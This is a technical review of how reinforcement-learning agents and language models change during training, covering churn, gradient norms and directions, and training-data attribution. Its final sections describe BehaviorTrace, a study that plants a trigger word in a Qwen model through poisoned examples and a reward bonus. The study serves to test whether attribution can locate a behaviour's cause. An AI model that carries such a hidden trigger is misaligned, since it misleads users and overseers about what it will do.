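#### What causes it

Interchangeable actions do not seem to explain the switching, although Atari games have many of them. In Pong, for example, only moving up, moving down and doing nothing matter, but the full controller has 18 actions. Churn was similar whether agents had the full set or only the actions that each game needs. When Schaul and colleagues gave an agent three copies of every action, the switches did not concentrate among the copies.

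Action gaps, the differences in estimated value between the best action and the others, matter more. Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of all actions except the best, widened these gaps and substantially reduced churn.

Churn, the change in chosen actions between updates, is not caused mainly by the agent's changing experience. After 50 million frames of ordinary training, Schaul and colleagues froze the policy that collected the data and kept training a copy of the network on that data. Churn stayed high, even when they replaced the moving learning targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, so that only a linear layer was still learning.

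In their explanation, each update to a deep network can shift the values of all actions in all states, and noisy training makes these shifts erratic. When two actions have similar values, a small shift is enough to switch the greedy action.

Preliminary runs with an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, showed similar rates of churn. Churn fell to zero in those runs because the learning rate followed a fixed schedule down to zero, so the decline does not show that the agent was becoming more certain.

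#### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues set ε, the probability of a random action, to zero after the first 2% of training, and DoubleDQN still learned well in many games. They then had the agent act with its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames, and this removed most of the churn from its behaviour. With no random actions and little churn, performance collapsed in most games. This is good evidence that churn makes the agent explore, although R2D2 performed less well with ε at zero and seemed to explore too little in half the games.

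Exploration needs only a small part of the churn. When the agent acted with a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, it kept most of the exploration benefit. Advantage Learning also outperformed ordinary Q-learning without random actions, despite its lower churn.

### How churn can feed on itself

Tang and Berseth are more concerned about the harm. They describe a cycle in agents that learn both a policy and a value network:

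1. An update to the value network also shifts its estimates in states outside the batch.
2. The shifted estimates change the direction of the next policy update.
3. The policy update also changes the agent's actions in other states.
4. Those actions help to determine the next learning targets for the value network, so the errors carry over into the following update.

Their remedy, CHAIN, takes a second batch of states at each update and penalizes the network for changing its outputs on those states. It reduced churn in all the types of agent they tested and usually raised returns. The gains were large for PPO with networks four times the normal width, where average return rose from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. CHAIN helped at nearly all network sizes under both learning-rate settings they tried, which makes it less likely that the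 penalty simply works like a lower learning rate.

These results are compatible with the benefits for exploration, because the agents in the Atari study had far more churn than exploration required.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent in a small grid of rooms. The agent's value network generalized wrongly to states it was not being trained on, and the agent learned to avoid the bottom room, even though the best route goes through it. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route.

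Churn may also be connected with plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn grew as agents lost plasticity over a sequence of tasks. They adapted CHAIN to this setting and tested it on 16 video games, training agents on five levels of each game in turn. The total score across games was 55.0 for ordinary PPO, 70.8 for PPO that started each level with a fresh network, and 101.8 for PPO with the churn penalty. Since a fresh network has lost no plasticity, the penalty must also help in some other way, and the higher scores alone don't prove that churn causes the loss. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also treats churn as a source of the problem and proposes a new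 type of network layer as a remedy.

### Changes in language models

For language models, researchers have mainly compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. Meng and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original Qwen2.5-32B and its trained versions at every token of the trained versions' answers. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO.

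They then tested whether the few changed positions matter. The original model wrote answers to AIME 2024 problems, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote the answers and the original model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded the threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that these substitutions changed.

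| Trained model | Who writes the answer | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Original model | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Original model | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Part of this result follows from the design, because a mixture that takes one model's token wherever the two differ noticeably is bound to behave much like that model. The more informative findings are that replacing only 4 to 10% of the tokens in each answer was enough, and that accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements. Most of the original model's tokens also looked reasonable in context, so a reader would not have identified them as the cause of the failures.

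A large divergence often left the top token unchanged. At positions with a Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was already the original's top token about 30% of the time, and more than 80% of the trained models' top tokens were among the original's top three. Exceptions include a training method in *Rebellious Student* (2026), which gives the top rank to a token with an original probability below 0.001 more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. A divergence above 0.1 only shows that the probabilities shifted, although the paper describes these positions as places where the model has "changed its mind".

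How much a token's probability changed between updates was a poor guide to whether the token mattered. Meng and colleagues trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model with extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities had recently moved most, and another with extra weight on those that had moved least. The two versions averaged 45.1% and 44.9% accuracy, respectively, compared with 42.5% for plain DAPO, over three runs each. They should have differed more if recent movement identified the important decisions.

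### Unstable choices may be well learned, or important

An agent can keep switching its greedy action in a state even after it has learned what to do there, because several actions may lead to the same return. In Pong, for example, the agent played about as well as possible while 5% of its greedy actions changed at every update.

A more careful inference is that unstable choices are unimportant. Results from the game Catch support this, within limits. Schaul and colleagues could calculate the true action gaps in Catch, and across 1,000 runs they found that late switching was concentrated in states where the gap was zero. Switches became steadily rarer in states where the choice mattered.

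But this was long after the agents had mastered a simple game. An agent that is still learning may switch because its estimates are wrong. If a driving agent wrongly gives braking and accelerating nearly equal values behind a stopping car, its greedy action may flip at every update, even though the choice is critical. The switching reflects how close the estimates are, so finding out how much the outcomes differ requires testing what happens after each action.

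### Stable choices may rest on something new

Low churn can be a sign of failure. In Freeway, one of the three DoubleDQN runs reached a high score. The other two collapsed to zero and had much lower churn. In Skiing, an R2D2 update changed the greedy action either in every sampled state or in none. Schaul and colleagues conclude that the Q-values hardly depended on the state.

Even a competent agent can keep making the same choices while its reasons for them change. This could happen to the two-door agent, because only the sum of its colour and position weights matters in training. Suppose it starts as a pure colour agent, with a colour weight of 2.2 and a position weight of 0, and the developer uses weight decay, a common setting that pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The reward pushes both weights up by the same amount, but the decay at first pulls down only the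 colour weight. With a decay coefficient of about 0.08, their effects on the sum cancel out, so it stays at 2.2 while each weight moves towards 1.1.

Throughout this process, the agent goes left 90% of the time in training, and all four measures stay at zero. If the red door were on the right, the agent's probability of going left would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 over the same period. The agent comes to depend on position as much as on colour, and no measure computed on training states can detect this change.

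### Choosing states to inspect

Churn most directly measures how far each update moves the policy. Tang and Berseth approximate the change at a state not used in the update as the product of the learning rate, the error at the trained state, and the overlap between the two states' gradients. A jump in churn at a constant learning rate can therefore come from larger errors, as Kalra and colleagues assume in their cart-pole example, or from greater gradient overlap between states.

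Churn also shows how sensitive a choice is to small changes in the network. An engineer who saves the greedy action for a fixed list of states can compare policies one update apart and 100 updates apart. If the action for a state differs in the first comparison but rarely in the second, the agent is probably switching back and forth between nearly equal options. A lasting switch, or one in a state with a large action gap, is a better place to start investigating. The engineer can run both checkpoints on that state and change one feature at a time. The list should also include some altered states, such as one with the two doors swapped.

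## What the size and direction of gradients show

An agent's choices change during training because each update changes the network's parameters, and the gradient largely determines the direction of that change. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is how fast the training objective would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Dashboards usually show only the gradient's size, called the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Some saliency maps also use gradients, but those gradients measure how the output responds to each input pixel while the parameters stay fixed.

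### What the logged number measures

The logged gradient norm can be far from the length of the true gradient of the expected return, because the training software estimates the gradient from a small batch of experience and replaces the return with a surrogate objective, such as PPO's clipped objective. Many libraries then shorten any gradient above a set length. This gradient clipping is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios.

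The gradient norm doesn't give the size of the update either. The popular optimizer Adam divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that this makes updates largely independent of the gradient's magnitude. The parameters can therefore change equally fast whether the norm is steady at 0.1 or at 10.

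Sampling noise makes the norm larger. If g is the true gradient, V the variance of an unbiased estimate from one episode, and B the number of independent episodes in the batch, the average squared norm is

‖g‖² + V/B

Wei and colleagues call the ratio V/‖g‖² the noise scale. For a simulated running robot with 200-step episodes, they measured a noise scale of about 4,000 with GRPO. At that scale, a gradient estimated from 64 episodes is typically about eight times as long as the true gradient, and one estimated from 1,024 episodes is about 2.2 times as long.

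Language models show the same effect. If noise dominates the gradient, quadrupling the batch size should halve the norm. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with 64 to 4,096 questions per batch. Up to 1,024 questions, the norm scaled as the batch size to the power −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise. It fell more slowly between 2,048 and 4,096. The learning rate also differed between runs, but the accuracy curves for batches of up to 1,024 questions were nearly the same, so the scaling is good evidence that the logged norm was mostly noise.

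A few episodes can also dominate a measure of gradient size. In *Trust What Repeats* (2026), which computes gradients for a humanoid robot through a learned model of its surroundings, 0.45% of the simulated episodes accounted for 99% of the summed squared gradient norms. Repeating episodes with fresh sensor noise showed that large gradients were only partly reproducible. Among episodes with norms 5 to 30 times the median, the average norm was 10 times the median, but the reproducible part was only about 3.8 times the median.

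A rising gradient norm may reflect noise rather than how much the agent has left to learn. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the gradient norm of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model climb around step 300, as the model's accuracy collapsed. They attribute the rise to noise because the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data, but they did not measure the noise and the true gradient separately.

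### Four causes of a gradient near zero

Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. It picks the better action with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z is a logit that training can adjust. The expected reward is p, and its gradient in z is

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

The gradient is 0.25 when the agent's probability of success, p, is 0.5. It is 0.000999 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999, so an agent that nearly always fails has the same gradient as one that nearly always succeeds.

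In a larger network, a gradient near zero can have at least four causes:

- **A solved task.** Nearly everything the agent does earns the maximum reward, so there is little to improve.
- **Uniform failure.** Nearly everything it tries earns the same low reward, so no action stands out as better. The agent may still be choosing at random among many bad actions.
- **A saturated policy.** One action has nearly all the probability. Small changes to the logits then barely affect the probabilities, whatever the action is worth.
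- **Dead or badly scaled units.** The signal disappears inside the network. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and if its input is negative in every state, it passes no gradient back. A tanh unit with an input of 5 multiplies the gradient that passes through it by 0.00018.

These causes can occur together. The agent with p = 0.001, for example, is both failing and saturated. Other measurements help to distinguish them:

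| Cause | Average reward | Variation in reward between attempts | Policy entropy | Gradients inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved task | High | Little | Any | Small throughout |
| Uniform failure | Low | Little | Any | Small throughout |
| Saturated policy | Any | Little, unless the environment is random | Near zero | Small throughout |
| Dead or badly scaled units | Any | Often considerable | Any | Small in particular layers or units |

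A plot of the gradients inside the network, like the one Kalra and colleagues used to diagnose their cart-pole agent, is most useful for finding dead units, because rewards and entropy cannot identify them.

The gradient norm can also be small because the training software left out data. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of correcting for differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. The method that discarded 95% of the answers had the smallest gradient norm, because most of the batch contributed nothing to the gradient.

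### The spread of rewards limits the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about solved tasks and uniform failure. For an input x, let V(x) be the model's expected reward and STD(x) the standard deviation of the reward over the answers it might give. With rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L γ(x) STD(x)^(2/3)

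where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ(x) is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish even if every answer is bad. The result also holds for PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each round of updates.

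The theorem gives only an upper limit, and the true gradient can be much smaller, so a wide spread of rewards doesn't guarantee a large gradient. In the two-action example, L and γ are both 1 and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.032 at p = 0.001. The limit is then 0.6, while the gradient is 0.001.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which the average reward was low and almost the same for every answer. In one, the model had to describe a table in a sentence, and in another it had to answer questions about a text. The pretrained models often just continued the input, so all their answers were about equally bad.

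Rewards also changed less during reinforcement learning for inputs with little spread. In the two datasets just described, the correlation between an input's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.46 and 0.48, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 under supervised training. Poor exploration could also explain this, because the model may never have tried a good answer. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They pretrained each network to favour certain labels and then, for some inputs, rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly succeeded. This is strong evidence that the small gradient itself slows learning.

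Adam didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch without changing each input's share. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus didn't help either. On the question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 after an initial supervised phase.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

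As in the UNIPO example, a GRPO group in which every answer passes or every answer fails has zero advantages. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact contribution of a mixed group. If k of G answers are correct, the update for that question, leaving aside clipping and any KL penalty, is

σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s₊ and s₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the incorrect answers. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and zero when none or all are. Bay and Yearick describe σ as exactly the size of the update. This is true in their one-parameter example, where s₊ − s₋ equals 1, but in a language model the size also depends on how much the two average gradients differ.

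The formula has the same symmetry between failure and success as the two-action case. It also makes the norm depend on a design choice, because GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation and its variant Dr. GRPO does not. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds that the gradient scales with √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO and with p(1 − p) in Dr. GRPO. For the two-action agent, the expected gradients are:

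| Success rate | Dr. GRPO, very large group | GRPO, very large group | GRPO, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Every row describes a single policy, and only the training formula differs between columns.

A group contributes nothing with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the question and G is the group size. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a Llama model's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% would give none at 64. The share can be higher in a failing run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of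 groups had zero gradient at the worst point of training.

An engineer would need the separate shares of all-pass and all-fail groups to interpret a falling gradient norm, but Hugging Face's metric for groups with identical rewards combines them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between relative performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This is unsurprising, since a model that fails more problems completely will usually score lower, but it shows that the all-fail share contains information missing from the combined figure.

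The gradient norm can also stay above zero when the rewards provide no learning signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished on these problems, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

### Large gradients and learning gains

Within one task, a larger gradient often means the agent is improving faster. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, where they trained Qwen and Llama models on several tasks at once. Gradient norms generally fell as rewards rose.

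The relation between gradient size and learning gains did not hold across tasks. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, simple arithmetic had squared gradient norms up to 33 times those of harder mathematics, yet it showed the smallest gains in the second half of training. In a mix of four tasks, programming had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains. Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. Average accuracy was lower than with uniform sampling in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.7 points. They could not explain the gradient imbalance by rewards, advantages or text length, and suggest that it comes from inherent differences between tasks. Some of it may be noise, which also raises squared norms.

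### Testing the direction against ten million samples

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports the classic test of whether gradients point the right way. The researchers trained PPO and TRPO agents to control simulated robots, including a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They compared pairs of gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

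They froze each policy at several points in training and computed a gradient from each of ten independent batches. They compared the ten gradients with one another and with a reference gradient, which for the humanoid came from ten million state-action pairs. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 pairs, the gradients agreed poorly in both comparisons. Agreement was worse for the humanoid, the hardest task, and declined as training went on. Similarity to the reference was sometimes zero or negative. The same was true of the steps the optimizer actually took.

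The agents kept improving despite the low cosines. Updates with a low cosine can still help, because two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.014, so a cosine of 0.1 would be a clear signal. Over many updates, the errors partly cancel while the shared direction adds up. This cannot explain progress from an update whose true cosine is zero or negative, but the agents did not depend on any single update.

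#### Value networks that fit the wrong target

PPO's value network is supposed to reduce this noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that it fit its training target closely, even on state-action pairs outside the training data, but its predictions of the actual returns on those pairs were off by about 50%. The target is the network's previous estimate plus an estimated advantage, so a network can match it closely and still be wrong about the return. A low value loss is therefore weak evidence of accurate value estimates. Explained variance has the same weakness if the software computes it against such targets.

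They also fitted a much more accurate value function to five million state-action pairs. As the baseline, it reduced the variance of the gradient considerably more than the agent's own value network did. At ordinary batch sizes, the agent's network improved the gradient only slightly compared with using no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward, so a small improvement in the gradient can evidently make a large difference over a whole run.

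#### A rising surrogate and a falling reward

Ilyas and colleagues moved the policy's parameters along the update direction and measured the surrogate objective and the true reward. They used a million state-action pairs to estimate the reward at each point. Early in training, the two mostly rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

Much larger batches brought TRPO's surrogate closer to the true reward, but PPO's update direction still lowered the reward. Noise alone therefore cannot explain the mismatch, and even a precise gradient of the surrogate may point towards a worse policy.

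### Later measurements of direction

Wei and colleagues measured gradients for a simulated pendulum and a running robot against references from about two million episodes. They found that the expected cosine follows a simple formula:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν is the noise scale, and c is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, so c = 1 for an unbiased method. At ν = 4,000 and c = 1, the expected cosine is about 0.12 for a batch of 64 episodes, 0.45 for 1,024 and 0.97 for 65,536. The formula's median error was 0.003 for the running robot and 0.015 for the pendulum.

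This helps explain the 2018 results. For the running robot, the noise scale rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to about 4,000 with 200-step episodes. The noise scale also rises near convergence, when the true gradient is small. Longer episodes also leave fewer independent samples in a batch. If an agent survives for 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,048 steps contains about two episodes.

PPO's critic usually reduced the noise in these measurements, but its errors also lowered c, and a larger batch cannot correct that bias. Better value estimates did not necessarily help. In a mathematics task, Wei and colleagues gave one critic the reference answer and solution. Its explained variance at the last token was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary critic, but the models' accuracy on held-out problems never differed by more than 0.9 points.

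There is less evidence on gradient direction in language models. *GradAlign* (2026) measures how closely each training problem's gradient matches the gradient on a validation set. Two independent sets of these scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Since GRPO commonly uses 8 or 16 answers per problem, the gradient for a single problem is probably very noisy.

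*BPPO* (2026) compares the gradients of different answers to the same question. Two correct answers, or two incorrect ones, had much more similar gradients than a correct and an incorrect answer, whose gradients had negative similarity. Part of this difference may arise because correct and incorrect answers have advantages of opposite sign.

Another possible signal is the cosine between successive gradients, which *GAC* (2026) uses to measure direction independently of the gradient's size. However, it may give little warning of trouble. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the cosine stayed normal in a run close to the limit of stability, then rose sharply around the collapse. The gradient norm can also be a late signal. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), it still looked normal when the token probabilities computed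 by the generating and training software had already begun to differ noticeably.

In some control problems, there may be no true gradient to estimate, though training software would still print a gradient norm. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the starting state leads to a completely different path. They show that in tasks with no time limit, the discounted return can be non-differentiable if the distance between nearby paths grows by a factor of more than 1/γ per step, or about 1% per step at γ = 0.99.

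### The same choices with a different gradient

A gradient depends on the rewards as well as the policy. If a developer swaps the rewards of the two-action agent with p = 0.9, so that its preferred action now earns 0, the gradient changes from +0.09 to −0.09. Until the next update, though, the agent makes the same choices for the same reasons. If both actions earn a reward of 1, the gradient is zero, and if the original rewards are multiplied by ten, the gradient rises to 0.9. The gradient describes how training would change the policy under these rewards, so it gives only indirect evidence about the agent's current choices. For example, a large gradient that reappears in fresh batches rules out a fully saturated policy and, if the objective has no penalty or bonus, shows that the agent's actions lead to different rewards.

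Comparing the gradients of individual experiences can help find which experiences strengthened a behaviour. But even a complete, noise-free gradient may not show what a choice depends on, because agents that rely on different cues can have identical gradients, as the two-door agents do.

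## Tracing behaviour back to training experience

Engineers can use training-data attribution to look for the past experiences that led a trained agent to behave oddly. These methods usually compare gradients, giving an experience a high score if it pushed the network's parameters in a direction that makes the behaviour more likely. Such scores have helped developers train agents faster, but there is much less evidence that they identify the experiences that led to a particular behaviour.

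### How a training record gets its score

A widely used method called TracIn works as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is a number that depends on the network's parameters, such as the log-probability of braking in a certain state.
2. Compute the target's gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the target fastest.
3. For each training record, compute the direction in which that record alone pushed the parameters.
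4. Take the dot product of the two directions (multiply them component by component and add up the results), and multiply it by the learning rate.
5. Add up these products over all the updates that used the record.

In symbols, the score of a record z is

score(z) = Σ η ∇f(θ) · g(z)

where f is the target, θ the parameters at each update, η the learning rate and g(z) the record's push. For a small step, the dot product approximates how much the target changes, so the score estimates how far the record raised or lowered the target. This reasoning assumes plain gradient steps, but many developers train with Adam, which rescales them.

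The dot product depends on the length of the record's gradient as well as its direction. Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the target's gradient is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the target:

| Record | Gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 6) | 6.3 | 2 | 0.32 |
| C | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
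| D | (−1, 5) | 5.1 | −1 | −0.20 |

Record B ranks first by dot product, although it mostly changed the second parameter. This ranking is partly justified, because B moved the target twice as far as A did. But B would also rank first for a target with the gradient (0, 1), so its high rank is weak evidence of a specific link to this behaviour. Cosine similarity ignores length and ranks A highest, but tied with C, which hardly changed the network. Ranking by length alone puts D second, even though D pushed against the target.

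Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that examples a model already predicts confidently have small gradients, so methods based on the dot product always give them low importance scores. They correct this by scaling every gradient to length 1 before comparing, which gives the cosine.

Sometimes no training record influences the behaviour. In the two-door example, every record changes the colour and position weights by the same amount. The probability of going left when the red door is on the right depends on the difference between the weights, so its gradient is at right angles to every record's update, and all the influence scores are zero. These scores are correct, because the position agent's preference for the left comes from its initial weights rather than from any training experience.

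### Each record changes what comes next

Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, as in supervised learning. In online reinforcement learning, each training record also affects which records the agent collects later. Suppose a cart-pole agent happens to make a push that saves a badly leaning pole, and the update makes that push more likely. The agent then survives longer and learns from states it would otherwise not have reached. Deleting the record of that push but keeping the later ones would leave a log of a training run that was very unlikely to happen.

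*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing one round of PPO at a time. Once the agent has collected the batch for a round, that batch is fixed, so TracIn applies. Each record is a single step, with its state, action, reward, value estimate and advantage.

They use two targets. The first is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, which shows what made that action more likely during the round. The second stands in for the return:

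average of log π(a|s) × Â(s, a)

where the average runs over the batch and Â is the estimated advantage. It rises when the policy shifts towards actions that did better than expected. The true return would be a noisier target, and the states it averages over change with the policy.

Hu and colleagues put the scores to three uses:

- **Diagnosing poor learning.** The records with the most negative scores for return tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a small grid with holes in it, many of these records were moves away from the goal with a positive advantage, or moves towards it with a negative one.
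- **Following a behaviour as it forms.** In a motorway simulation, they looked for the records that most encouraged the agent to slow down behind another car. Early on, these were simply records where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later they came mostly from similar situations, and near the end of training the scores were mostly noise.
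- **Intervening.** They removed records with negative scores for return and repeated the round from the same starting policy. Returns mostly improved, whereas removing a similar number of random records mostly lowered them.

Filtering every round this way matched ordinary PPO in 20 to 67% fewer rounds across six tasks. Removing every record with a negative score was often excessive. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, it saved 9% of the rounds on average, while removing only the worst eighth of those records saved 28%. The 20 to 67% range comes from using the best setting for each task, so the savings on a new task would probably be somewhat smaller.

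These experiments are good evidence that the scores can be used to find records that hold back learning. They are weaker evidence that the scores explain behaviour, because the removal tests used the return target. For the action target, Hu and colleagues describe the top records but do not test whether the agent would still slow down without them. They also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, since a score for one round leaves out the record's later effects.

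#### Following influence over several rounds

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how removing one record would affect later updates, both directly and by changing the data the agent collects. In Lunar Lander, they found records that looked harmful within a round but helped in the long run.

They checked the estimates by retraining on two simulated robots. They removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each set, and let the agent collect fresh data after the removal. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, and 0.19 and 0.22 for the new method. The new method is better, but both are poor predictors even over the two rounds tested. In FrozenLake, a much simpler task, the correlations for individual records were 0.54 and 0.69.

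### Filtering a language model's answers

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) extends the local approach to language models that solve reasoning problems. Each record is a complete answer, and the target is the probability the model assigns to the worked solutions in a validation set. Before each PPO update, the method discards answers with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

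They chose PPO because GRPO makes it hard to isolate one answer's contribution. For example, removing one of two correct answers from a group of eight changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which raises the remaining correct answer's advantage from about 1.7 to about 2.4.

The method improved results for five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model trained this way answered 69.9% correctly, compared with 59.1% after ordinary PPO. Discarding half the answers at random worked less well, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on less data.

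Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning in answers that reached the correct result. In mathematics, 23 to 30% of such answers with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11 to 19% of those with positive scores. The scores therefore carry some information about the reasoning, although most of the correct answers that the method discarded had none of the flaws GPT-4o was asked to find. Because the validation solutions spell out their steps, the scores may also partly reflect how closely an answer matches their style.

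### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Better training results don't show that attribution can find the cause of a given behaviour. Testing that requires knowing the cause beforehand, so Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and released the test as BehaviorTrace.

The planted behaviour was to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". A short supervised phase introduced the link with ten examples. The model then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, and during the first 200, half of its answers could receive a large bonus for containing the word. The answers that received the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. Nautiyal ran the experiment with three random seeds, and at the end of training the model wrote the word in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

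#### Finding the right training steps

The first test ranked training steps by their gradients and gave every answer within a step the same score. The measure was the share of the top N answers that had received the bonus, where N was the total number of answers that received it. One of the rankings used only the length of the gradient, not the behaviour.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
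| **All steps** | | | |
| Cosine with the behaviour | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn variant | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient length only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| **Early steps with a non-zero gradient** | | | |
| Cosine with the behaviour | 47.3% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Gradient length only | 46.6% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Chance | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| Best possible | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

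Gradient length alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and on two of the three seeds it beat every method that used the behaviour, so a result four times better than chance is less impressive than it looks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so the steps with the bonus had larger gradients and could be picked out without considering the gradients' direction.

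Every method was within about three percentage points of chance on the early steps that had a gradient. The methods had little room to do better, because all the answers in a step shared one score, and even a perfect ranking would have been only 10 to 12 points above chance. The experiment is strong evidence that a high score over the whole run can be misleading, but it doesn't show that gradients contain no information about individual answers.

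Nautiyal's result is also weak evidence about the local framework of Hu and colleagues. The baseline modelled on that framework only considered a late window of training, after the bonus had ended. It therefore could not have found the cause, however well its scores worked within a round, and it scored zero over the whole run.

#### Finding the right answers

For the second test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each answer. The training logs did not include the answers' text, so he generated new answers from the model as it was at step 100. He then measured how often a score ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it in the same group, where chance is 0.5.

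Here fluency, the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, did at least as well as any gradient method. At that point 82 to 93% of the answers contained the word, so an answer without it was improbable almost by definition. After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient length | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

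Judging by seed 0 alone, direction seems useless, whereas in seed 1 it seems to work and length doesn't. Even the seed-1 result is unreliable, because the score for direction fell to 0.526, indistinguishable from chance, with a fresh set of answers from the same model. Statistical intervals computed from one set of answers do not include this variation.

#### A signal at single tokens

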